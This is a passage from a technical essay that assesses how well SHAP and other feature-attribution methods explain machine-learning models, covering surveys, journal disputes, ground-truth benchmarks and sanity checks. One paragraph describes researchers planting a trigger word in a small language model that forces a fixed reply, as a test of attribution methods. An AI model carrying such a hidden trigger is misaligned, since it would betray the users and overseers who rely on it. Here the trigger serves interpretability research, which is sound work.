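| Used the LIME library | 3 | 14 |
| Combined several methods | 6 | 13 |
| Proposed a new explanation method | 16 | 33 |

About a third of the researchers who proposed a new method evaluated it, compared with a tenth of those who used SHAP as it was. So typical SHAP users, whose choice is supposed to be evidence that it works, were among the least likely to check. But the review relied on one person's manual classification, and it would have counted teams that checked their explanations without reporting it as not having checked. The sample also leaves out SHAP users who never called their model explainable.

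Suppose each team that checks has a 5% chance of finding and publishing a particular fault (this number is also invented). If all 102 teams in the SHAP row had checked independently, the chance that none of them published it would be about 0.5%. If only ten had checked, it would be about 60%.

Validation of explanations seems more common in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found some validation of the explanations in 193 of them. The review excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, which probably raised the share. Most of the post-hoc explanations were visualisations such as heat maps. Methods that score features, the family SHAP belongs to, appeared in 111 of the 305 studies that used only post-hoc explanations.

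But how studies validated their explanations matters more than what share of them did. Of the 193 studies, 104 relied on the opinions of experts or users, 74 mixed several approaches, and only 10 relied on quantitative metrics and 8 on clinical knowledge. (These figures add up to 196, so a few studies may be counted twice.) A radiologist who agrees that a heat map falls on the tumour confirms that the explanation is plausible, but doesn't test whether the model used the tumour.

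*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. A Scopus search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and a second search, for terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, narrowed these to 253. Three reviewers scored each of the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included some kind of evaluation with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254 papers.

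The 0.7% is hard to accept because the second search required a word such as "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview" in the title or abstract. Neither "user study", a standard name for this kind of research, nor a phrase like "twelve radiologists rated the explanations" would match. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria could be wrong but say that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%.

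Other surveys suggest an error of at least that size. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users. In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. These surveys cover different literatures, so none gives the true rate for the field. Evaluation with people is uncommon, but the claim that fewer than 1% of papers include it depends heavily on the search terms.

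The same 617 papers provide the best evidence on the other side. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of them claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched theirs on 88% of a sample of 25 questions. They did not have it assess the quality of the evaluations. Only 18% of the papers dealt with feature attribution or saliency maps. Still, researchers who study explanations seem to test them far more often than people who apply them.

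People who use SHAP can reasonably leave the testing to specialists, just as patients don't run trials of their own medicines. But patients can trust a medicine because of what its trials found, and the number of prescriptions adds little. If specialists have tested SHAP, confidence in it should likewise depend on their results, some of which are poor. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, SHAP did little better than guesswork at identifying which small change to a feature would raise a model's output.

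### Whether adopters judge independently

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked why they had chosen those methods. Respondents could give several reasons. Eighteen named ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 named popularity, and 10 named rigorous research backing.

The sample is small, but the answers show how a method can gain users because it is already popular. If a hundred teams adopt SHAP and ninety of them do so because the first ten did, their adoption provides about as much evidence as ten judgements. It provides even less if the first ten chose SHAP because the library was easy to install. Ease of use and the speed of TreeSHAP are real advantages, but an unfaithful method could have both. Mainali and Weber likewise connect the popularity of SHAP and LIME with their easy-to-use libraries.

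In their reply, Li and colleagues cite two studies to support the statement that biologists widely use SHAP. Both studies list an R. Xia as an author, and Rong Xia is also an author of the reply. It is normal for researchers to cite their own group's work, if that happened here, but two papers from one group are weak evidence of what other biologists concluded.

Google Scholar's citation counts also combine citations from a method's users, its critics and the inventors of competing methods. Mainali and Weber's own criticism raised the SHAP paper's total by one. They reported that the paper that introduced LIME had 12,504 citations on the same date, less than 2% below the SHAP paper's total. If citations measured correctness, the two methods would be about equally correct, but they often give different scores for the same prediction.

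Researchers can also cite a paper without following its advice. In 2017 Miller and colleagues criticised explainable AI for neglecting tests with people. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of the 253 papers in their narrower set cited this criticism. Six of the 11 evaluated their method with people, about the same proportion as among the rest, though 11 papers are too few to prove much.

### Whether anyone would notice a wrong explanation

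Popularity is better evidence when users get feedback. A team that adopts a new prediction method can compare its predictions with known outcomes and go back to the old method if the errors increase. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictive performance improved on shared benchmarks, and that research on explanations has no such signal. This is their reply to the suggestion that explanation methods might do without foundations for now, since deep learning also spread before anyone had a good theory of it.

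SHAP users have little to compare their scores with. In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 used sanity checks, 12 used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it from their expectations.

Experts who check explanations against what they already know tend to notice the surprising ones, whether or not they are false. The loan officer described earlier would question a faithful plot that showed postcode as important and accept a false one that showed income. Thousands of such officers would complain often about surprising explanations and very rarely about false ones that look sensible.

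Scientists get some feedback when they follow up a feature in the laboratory. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* lists studies that used SHAP or a variant to find skin bacteria associated with particular traits, and DNA sites that predict age or smoking, but notes that each study needed further investigation to confirm the features. If an experiment fails to confirm a feature, the researcher can't easily tell whether SHAP misdescribed the model or correctly described a model that had learned a coincidence. A successful experiment is also ambiguous, because a gene can matter to a disease even if the model never used it.

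Outsiders could find faults that the original team missed, but only if they have the model or can rebuild it. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that only 65 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies provided code.

Errors will also go unnoticed if nobody acts on the explanations. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", and people often discard them. They describe a heat map that correctly marks a lesion that the radiologist had already found in a mammogram. The map identifies no risk factors and doesn't help her decide what to do next. If it had marked the wrong spot, she would have treated the patient the same way.

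The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives this claim only partial support. Thirteen of the 34 respondents had difficulty integrating explanations into their workflows, but 15 said the methods had helped significantly and another 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both are good reasons to be cautious about the reported benefits, though neither shows that the respondents were mistaken. The survey does not show how often an explanation changes a decision.

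They propose making claims about explanations testable in the setting where people will use them. Researchers would define what an explanation is for, state a claim that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness against that claim, name a concrete use, and evaluate the method with its intended users. Because studies with people are expensive, the proposal also allows automatic metrics if researchers have first shown that better scores go with better performance on the task. A method that became popular after passing such tests would be comparable to the 86% case.

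The argument from popularity also implies that people would abandon SHAP if researchers found serious faults, a prediction that has partly failed. Researchers have found irrelevant features that score higher than relevant ones and, as Mainali and Weber note, classifiers built to fool post-hoc methods. Yet feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in the 2026 survey, used by 24 of the 34 respondents. It is doubtful that many of these users knew about the faults and decided they didn't matter for their purposes, since 15 of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation.

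### The dispute in the journals

SHAP's critics have sometimes argued from numbers too. In 2025 and 2026 Yoshiyasu Takefuji, a data scientist at Musashino University in Tokyo, and several co-authors criticised the use of feature importance in published studies. In *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning*, published in *Water Research*, Takefuji (2025) objected to how Maußner and colleagues had interpreted SHAP results. In *Methodological Concerns in Radiomics*, Iwata, Oka and Takefuji criticised the use of SHAP in a study of thyroid tumours, and Fu, Mei and colleagues replied in *Response to the Letter*. Takefuji also wrote a letter on the related subject of feature selection, which Fraunhoffer, Iovanna and Dusetti (2025) answered in *Reply to the Letter to the Editor regarding ‘Chi-squared and P-values’*.

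One example is an exchange about circular RNA, a form of RNA whose ends join to make a loop. Li and colleagues had built CircRM, which detects chemical modifications in these molecules from sequencing data. Its AUC was between 0.769 and 0.855 for three types of modification. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen modified site higher than a randomly chosen unmodified one. SHAP ranked a site's position in the gene and its distance from a certain sequence pattern among the most important features.

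Oka, Takemura and Takefuji (2026), in *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling*, made three main objections. A high AUC does not show that the feature ranking reflects biology. Tree-based models can favour continuous features, such as position, over sparse yes-or-no features that record short sequences. SHAP scores depend on the reference data, so they may not reflect the model's behaviour near a particular input.

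Li and colleagues replied that their critics had confused two models. One predicted modifications from the sequencing machine's electrical signals. They had applied SHAP to the other, which they had trained separately on features of the genome sequence. They also said that they had used SHAP to explore which features might be associated with the predictions, not to provide definitive evidence of causes. They agreed that every attribution method has limitations and called the suggested alternatives valuable.

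The reply corrects a mistake in the letter, which had criticized a model that mixed signal measurements with sequence features. SHAP was not used to explain any such model. But the correction also narrows what the SHAP scores can show, because they describe a different model from the one that detects modifications from the signals. The objection that a good AUC doesn't validate a ranking still holds. The worry about continuous features also holds, at least in part, since position and distance were among the features that ranked highly. However, if the model that SHAP explained did rely too heavily on those features, their high scores would correctly reflect this, and the fault would lie in the model.

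Oka and colleagues also cite "a survey of more than 300 peer-reviewed studies" that reports systematic skew in feature importance under closely related conditions. This argument has the same weakness as counting SHAP's users. They leave the details to a supplement and don't say in the letter how many of the studies tested SHAP, how the studies established the correct importance, or whether they reached their conclusions independently. One well-designed experiment with known attributions could be more informative than the number of studies. Similarly, several letters that share an author and make a similar argument are not several independent findings.

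As a remedy, they recommend, among other techniques, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. These two measure how closely the order of cases on one variable matches their order on another, so computing them between a feature and an outcome doesn't involve the model. In the earlier example, the model returns $x_1$ and ignores its exact copy $x_2$, yet both features have a perfect rank correlation with the output. An auditor who relied on rho would wrongly conclude that the model used both.

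Rank correlation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is yes and 0 otherwise. Changing either input always changes the output, yet each input has a rank correlation of zero with the output, because the output is 1 half the time whether that input is yes or no. SHAP gives each input a score of 0.25 when the output is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0.

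Oka and colleagues describe these measures as a way to study associations in the data, and a biologist may well care more about those than about the model. Spearman's rho is simple and needs no background data, but it is a poor check on SHAP because the two can disagree when both are correct. *Machine learning models for risk prediction of diabetic retinopathy* compares SHAP rankings with rankings from Spearman correlation and two other techniques, and cites moderate agreement (correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for the top features) as support for the stability of its results. That level of agreement could arise even if the SHAP scores were not faithful to the model.

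### What wide use does support

Wide use is good evidence that the software runs. Thousands of people have tried the SHAP library on different models and datasets, which is likely to expose crashes and obvious errors. Users can also check with simple arithmetic that the scores add up as they should.

That check can miss errors even in the calculation, because KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up to the right total. The earlier estimates of 0.30 and 0.45 have the right total although both are wrong, so any number of users could add them up without noticing the error. Chen and colleagues' comparison of estimators with exact results is better evidence of estimation accuracy, regardless of how many people use SHAP.

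A popular method also attracts critics, so its users can look up how it fails. Researchers have published warnings about poorly chosen background data, correlated features and attempts to read local effects from SHAP scores. A new method with few users may have worse problems that nobody has looked for yet. This is a reason to prefer SHAP to an obscure alternative, if the user reads the warnings.

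A common method makes studies easier to compare. If two hospitals explain their mortality models with marginal TreeSHAP and the same background data, a difference between their plots is less likely to come from the choice of explanation method. It isn't enough for both to use SHAP, since one could use the marginal version and the other the conditional version. Practice is also less uniform than readers might expect from the citation counts. The 24 survey respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

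## Tests on models whose workings are known

Researchers can test SHAP more directly by running it on a model for which they already know the correct attributions, called the ground truth. If SHAP's scores differ from the ground truth, the software may have estimated the SHAP values badly, or the value function may suit a different question. The ground truth may also reflect something SHAP was not designed to measure. Studies usually report the size of the error, and readers have to work out the cause.

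### Where the answer key comes from

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes three sources of ground truth: transparent models, controlled data and human annotations.

The most direct way to find the correct attributions is to use a transparent model. The researcher either writes the model's formula or trains a model whose output is the sum of separate parts, then reads each part's contribution from the model itself.

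With a planted signal, the researcher controls the data rather than the model. She might simulate borrowers whose repayment depends only on past defaults, then train an ordinary model on them. She knows what relation the model could have learned, but not whether it learned it. If defaults are more common in some postcodes, the model may rely partly on postcode, and a faithful explanation would score lower for including it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore separates the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model. Simulated data can also test claims about real relations, but for those the truth about the data-generating process is the one that matters.

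Human annotators mark the parts of an input that they consider important. As *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out, the model may solve the task in a different and perhaps counter-intuitive way, so these annotations are better for judging whether an explanation is plausible than whether it reflects how the model works.

Some benchmarks take their reference attributions from another explanation method. In October 2025, Islam, Weber and colleagues proposed judging SHAP and LIME on synthetic flight-delay data against attributions from AddCBR, a method of their own, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. Close agreement would show that SHAP resembles AddCBR, which itself needs validating. To test AddCBR, Islam and colleagues delete features and observe how the predictions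 change.

### A test from start to finish

The first step is to build a model, such as one that outputs $x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the background data contain all eight combinations equally often. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), for which the output is 5.

The true contributions, read from the formula, are 1 from the first part and 4 from the product. The two parts average 0.5 and 1 over the background data.

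Next, the researcher runs the explainer. Exact marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ 1.5 each. (The product alone behaves like the loan rule, so its scores are four times 0.375.)

Scoring is harder because the formula doesn't determine how to divide the product's 4 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The MatchEffects algorithm, from Carmichael and Scheirer's *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), avoids this problem by comparing sums. It links each part of the model to the scores of the features in that part. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so the scorer also adds the averages back. The totals are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first part and 3 + 1 = 4 for the product. SHAP passes because both totals match the model's values.

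Suppose a short run of KernelSHAP had returned 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6 instead. After the same adjustment, the contributions would be 1.2 and 3.8, a Euclidean distance of 0.28 from the key. Cosine distance compares only the proportions, so it can be tiny even when a minor feature has a large relative error. Here it is about 0.002, although the score for $x_1$ is 40% too high.

Comparing sums also hides errors within a group. An explainer that gave 3 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_3$ would pass. If every feature interacted with every other, there would be only one group, and any explanation with the right total would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also measure how closely the model's parts correspond to individual scores. This measure is 1 when every part contains a single feature, and 0.75 in this example.

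### How a wrong key spoils the test

Researchers have often treated a linear model's coefficients as the correct attributions. If the model is $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and both features average 0.5 in the background data, the average output is 2.5. The output at the point being explained, (1, 0.5), is 3.5.

| What the key measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output per unit of the feature (the coefficient) | 2 | 3 |
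| Change in output if the feature fell to zero | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contribution relative to the background average | 1 | 0 |

The exact SHAP values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The coefficients rank $x_2$ first, so a test that used them as the correct answer would mark SHAP wrong even though its values are calculated correctly. Changing $x_2$ by one unit does have the larger effect, but $x_2$ is at its average for this input, so it can't explain why the output is above average.

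Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier studies for choosing this key. They also object to using gradients, because a feature can have a negative gradient and still contribute positively. In the model $f = -2x$, where $x$ again averages 0.5, the gradient is −2 everywhere, but an input of 0 contributes +1.

The coefficients of a linear model can be a fair standard for checking a global SHAP ranking when the features vary equally. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value in such a model is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. If the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 3, $x_2$ ranks first when both features vary equally, but $x_1$ ranks first when it varies twice as much as $x_2$, because 2 × 2 is more than 3.

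### Additive models

For their main experiment, Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with different numbers of features and interactions. A typical formula might be $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, with two other features that the formula ignores. They tested KernelSHAP, LIME, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence plots. SHAPR is a version of conditional SHAP, MAPLE fits local linear models with the help of a tree ensemble, and partial dependence plots average a model's output as one feature varies.

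Every method's errors grew as the formulas gained more features, more interactions, and interactions among more features. KernelSHAP did best. LIME appeared to improve on models with more features only because its average left out the many harder models it had failed to explain.

They also trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. The errors below are average cosine distances from the true contributions.

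| Data | Model | KernelSHAP | SHAPR | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Additive curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 |
| House prices | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| Reoffending | Additive curves | 0.000 | not run | 0.781 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.062 |
| Credit | Additive curves | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 |
| Credit | Neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 |
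| Digits | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 |

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the explainers eventually fail, especially when features interact, and trace this to assumptions such as feature independence. That diagnosis is doubtful for KernelSHAP. Exact marginal SHAP would pass their test however strongly the features in a group interacted, provided that it explained the additive sum and used the same background data as the answer key. Additivity lets SHAP explain each part of the model separately. The dummy axiom gives features outside a part no credit for it, and efficiency makes the scores of the features inside it sum to the right amount. KernelSHAP's errors must then come from estimation, either because it sampled too few coalitions or because its regularisation, which limits how many features receive a score, removed some that mattered.

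SHAPR's larger errors have different causes. Conditional SHAP shares credit among correlated features, even across separate parts of a model, which conflicts with the test's answer key. Even exact conditional values would therefore fail on correlated data. SHAPR must also estimate how the features depend on each other, and the test can't measure how much of the error comes from this estimation.

LIME scored lower partly because of the scoring rule. For the model $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$, a straight line fitted close to the input has a slope of about 6. The scorer multiplies this slope by the feature's value and gets about 18, but the true contribution is 9. LIME would fail the test even though it described the local slope well.

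### Strings with a known pattern

*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) describes an earlier test that used planted signals. The paper first compares SHAP and LIME on a standard mushroom dataset. A random forest predicted which mushrooms were poisonous almost perfectly, but the two methods gave different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous ones. The data alone weren't enough to tell which method was right, or whether both were.

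They therefore generated strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols until a finished string remains. A string was positive if the generator had used some final rule more than a set number of times. In one of their examples, the threshold is two and the string is 11000000. The generator used the rule that writes 00 three times to produce the last six symbols, so the string is positive and those six zeros are the correct explanation. The decisive symbols can appear in different places in different strings, so a model can't just learn that one position matters.

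Researchers trained random forests on strings, then ran TreeSHAP and LIME on the positive strings that the forests classified correctly. They measured the share of top-scoring symbols that belonged to the correct explanation. SHAP's share was 26% higher than LIME's on average in the first experiment, 37% higher across grammars of varying complexity, and 49% higher with a larger alphabet.

These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how a random choice of symbols would score. For strings of 20 symbols, a rule had to appear more than six times, so the correct explanation contained at least seven symbols. Six symbols chosen at random would score at least 35% on average. If each use of the rule produced two symbols, that average would be at least 70%.

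The answer key is also based on the labelling rule, not on what the forest learned. Checking only correct predictions reduces this problem, but a forest can classify a string correctly for the wrong reason. The results suggest that this happened. SHAP's accuracy rose with the amount of training data, as the forests' did, and the two had a correlation of 0.62 across the grammars. SHAP may have scored lower because it faithfully described poor forests.

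The scoring rule also doesn't match SHAP's purpose. Yalcin and colleagues call an explanation correct if its symbols guarantee a positive label whatever the rest of the string contains, which is close to the logical definition of sufficiency that Létoffé and colleagues use. For a labelling rule that counts repeated pairs, SHAP scores should mostly match this criterion, because each pair that counts towards the threshold raises the average output. For other labelling rules, exact SHAP can give a decisive feature a score of zero.

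### Networks built by hand

Later work tried to remove doubt about what a model has learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network had one known behaviour. They compare this to unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time. They used a reference input of zeros for most of the networks and repeated each test with five random versions of the network.

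Every method did well on a plain weighted sum, where even the worst mean squared error was 0.005. Differences appeared when features interacted.

One test gives a feature a different weight depending on a yes-or-no feature. Lee and colleagues suggest a credit model in which salary matters more for some ages than for others. Suppose a unit of salary adds 1 to a young client's score and 3 to an old client's. For an old client with a salary of 1, the output is 3. The reference is a young client with no salary, for whom the output is 0. The contributions depend on the order in which the researcher returns the features to their reference values:

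| Rule | Salary | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Remove salary first, then age (the benchmark's key) | 3 | 0 |
| Remove age first, then salary | 1 | 2 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 2 | 1 |

The benchmark uses one feature order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders, so even exact Shapley values would have some error on it. On the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.073 and integrated gradients 0.000.

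In another test, one feature cancels another, and the key is calculated in a different order, by removing the cancelling feature first. In Lee and colleagues' example, a patient's normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk of death, but it doesn't here because a drug has brought the fever down. If temperature alone would change the output by 1 and the drug cancels this, the key assigns 1 to temperature and −1 to the drug. Shapley's rule gives ½ and −½, and gradient methods give 0 for both because the cancellation makes the gradient zero.

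An error of ½ adds a quarter as much squared error as an error of 1. Integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on this test, so exact Shapley values should have had about 0.044 if the networks followed this pattern. Shapley value sampling had 0.055, so most of its apparent error seems to come from the answer key.

KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 on the same networks. It estimates the same Shapley values, so the scoring rule can't explain the gap between 0.470 and 0.055, which comes from poor estimation. The same problem appeared in a network that returned true only when all its inputs were true, where KernelSHAP's error was 0.355 against 0.010.

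Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its reliance on a linear surrogate model. This explanation is incomplete, because KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model, linear or not, if it includes every coalition. The cancellation test has 20 features, which form more than a million coalitions. With a small sample, the fit depends heavily on which coalitions the sample contains, and interactions make this worse. A user can check whether the scores are stable by repeating the run.

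The benchmark also exposed a fault in the Captum software library. Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a neural network, gave large scores to features that had no effect on the prediction. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied at the wrong layer. When they corrected it, the error fell from 62.9 to 0.

### The Bank of England experiment

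Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England, published an experiment on correlated features in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog. They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

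The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. They then compared each method's ranking with the ranking of the true weights, using Spearman's rho for the top ten features, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

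With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose.

Cickovic and Serafino take this as evidence that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they scored the explanations against the weights that generated the data, not against the workings of the fitted models. A random forest may split on a feature that is only correlated with an important one. A faithful ranking would then include that feature, and the test would count it as an error. All four explanation methods got worse together, which fits this account but would also fit a weakness that the methods share.

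Linear regression can separate the two. With 50,000 rows and mostly weak correlations, it should recover the weights closely unless the noise is very large. Exact marginal SHAP would then rank the features almost correctly, as long as they varied by similar amounts. If SHAP still ranked them badly, the likely causes would be conditional SHAP, features on different scales, or poor estimation. The post doesn't say which version of SHAP it used or how it scaled the features. Comparing the SHAP rankings with the fitted regression's coefficients would have been a better test of faithfulness.

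The experiment is still a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what determines the outcome. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting scores for groups of correlated features and examining how the output changes when the inputs change.

In a July 2026 conference abstract, Alkhonini and Fkih compared explanation methods on XAI-Bench, another synthetic benchmark. They found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high, whereas Carmichael and Scheirer had found SHAP more accurate than MAPLE. The results could differ because XAI-Bench derives its ground truth from the distribution of the data, while Carmichael and Scheirer derived theirs from the model.

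### When the model ignores the planted signal

The main objection to planted signals is that the trained model may not use them. Lee and colleagues showed this with images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When each object appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients placed about 95% of its attributions on the object in a convolutional network. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to 53%. The network had learned to use the background, so an explanation that stayed on the object would have been less faithful. A test that treated the object as the correct answer would have counted the model's use of the background as an error in the explanation.

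Lee and colleagues built networks by hand, so nobody has to guess what those networks compute. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, and most attribution methods scored worse on these. But they judged the methods on both kinds of network against the correct attributions for the hand-built ones, so some of the extra error may arise because the trained networks learned something different.

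Another solution is to plant the signal, train the model, and then measure how the model's output changes when part of the input is removed. Hesse and colleagues did this with FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. If removing the wings lowers the model's output by 0.3, the wings get a score of 0.3, regardless of what the model was supposed to learn. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, time series and tables. Their time-series model had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.63, but they could still measure how its output changed when they removed parts of the input.

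The resulting answer key describes the model, but it can still be the wrong key for checking SHAP. For the loan applicant with a low income and a past default, removing one problem at a time gives each feature a score of 0, while SHAP gives each −0.125.

The mismatch is greater in the tabular test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into 100 steps and define its importance as the change in output when it drops by one step. Their labels depend on whether a sum of three terms exceeds 0.6. The first term is $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2)$ and the third is $0.125\sin(\pi x_3/2)$. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0.1, the two measures rank them in opposite orders, even for the sum alone:

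| Measure | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_3 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the feature drops one step | 0.00006 | 0.0019 |
| Contribution relative to the average | +0.18 | −0.06 |

The sine curve is almost flat at $x_1 = 1$, so a small step there barely changes the sum, although the high value of $x_1$ adds more to it than an average value would. The one-step key measures how the sum changes for nearby inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can't in general infer this from SHAP scores.

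Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. A poor result for SHAP on their tabular test would mostly confirm that SHAP doesn't measure local slopes. On the images, estimation error may also contribute to a poor result, because they gave KernelSHAP 25 samples per explanation and LIME 1,500.

### Whether results carry over to complex models

A method that explains a three-part formula may still fail on a large neural network. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance, but they argue that only such networks guarantee that a model behaves as expected, and that they isolate behaviours, such as interactions, that real models share. Carmichael and Scheirer add that an explainer that does badly on simple additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on opaque ones. A failure on a known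 model is therefore more informative than a pass, provided that the failure doesn't come from a fault in the reference answer.

Lee and colleagues also ran a more complex test, in which they trained a small language model to give a fixed one-character reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and measured how much credit each method gave to that word. One version of the model kept its general abilities and answered 50.8% of school maths problems correctly, about the same as the original. The other learned the trigger more aggressively, and its maths score fell to 8.0%.

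| Method | Aggressively trained version | Version that kept its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word or word fragment at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but a high score on the more specialized model did not predict the score on the more normal one. The methods may have failed on the second model, or its reply may have depended on more of the prompt than the trigger word. The scores can't separate these possibilities because the answer key counts only the trigger word as important.

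How well a result generalizes also depends on what the test measured. Interventional TreeSHAP does the same exact calculation for three trees as for a thousand, so if it passes a test of estimation accuracy on a small tree model, it should also be accurate on larger ones. KernelSHAP's accuracy depends on the number of features, the interactions and the sample size, so a bank with 60 correlated features would learn little from its success on a model with three. The bank could instead write a formula with 60 features and realistic interactions, apply the formula to its own data, and run KernelSHAP with the settings it intends to use. It would then know the true contributions, and any difference between KernelSHAP's output and the exact marginal values would be estimation error.

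## Sanity checks: what every explanation must pass

A sanity check tests for a property that every acceptable explanation has. Unlike tests on known models, it doesn't require a set of correct attributions, so researchers can run it on a model whose workings nobody knows. In a typical check, researchers scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes.

Failing a sanity check is more informative than passing one. If a heat map stays the same after a researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers, the map can't show what the model learned. If the map changes, it depends on the weights, but perhaps not in a useful way. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels with its output would pass every time, but its maps would be worthless. Sarpong and Commey therefore call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

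Failing a sanity check also rules a method out only for certain purposes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared explanation methods with an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like the heat maps of some popular explanation methods. An edge detector is useful for finding edges, but it can't help anyone debug a model because it doesn't use one.

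### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first randomises a trained network's weights. The researcher explains the network's prediction for an image, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and explains the same image again. She then randomises the next layer down, and continues until the whole network is random, comparing each new explanation with the original. In a variant, she randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

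In the second test, the researcher shuffles the training labels at random and trains the same kind of network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can do this only by memorising, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The researcher then compares its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps for CT scans are the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, they don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

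Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity by correlating the rank order of the pixel scores, both with their signs and as absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure based on the direction of edges.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output with respect to each pixel | Passed |
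| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find important regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a reference image and the actual one | Mixed |

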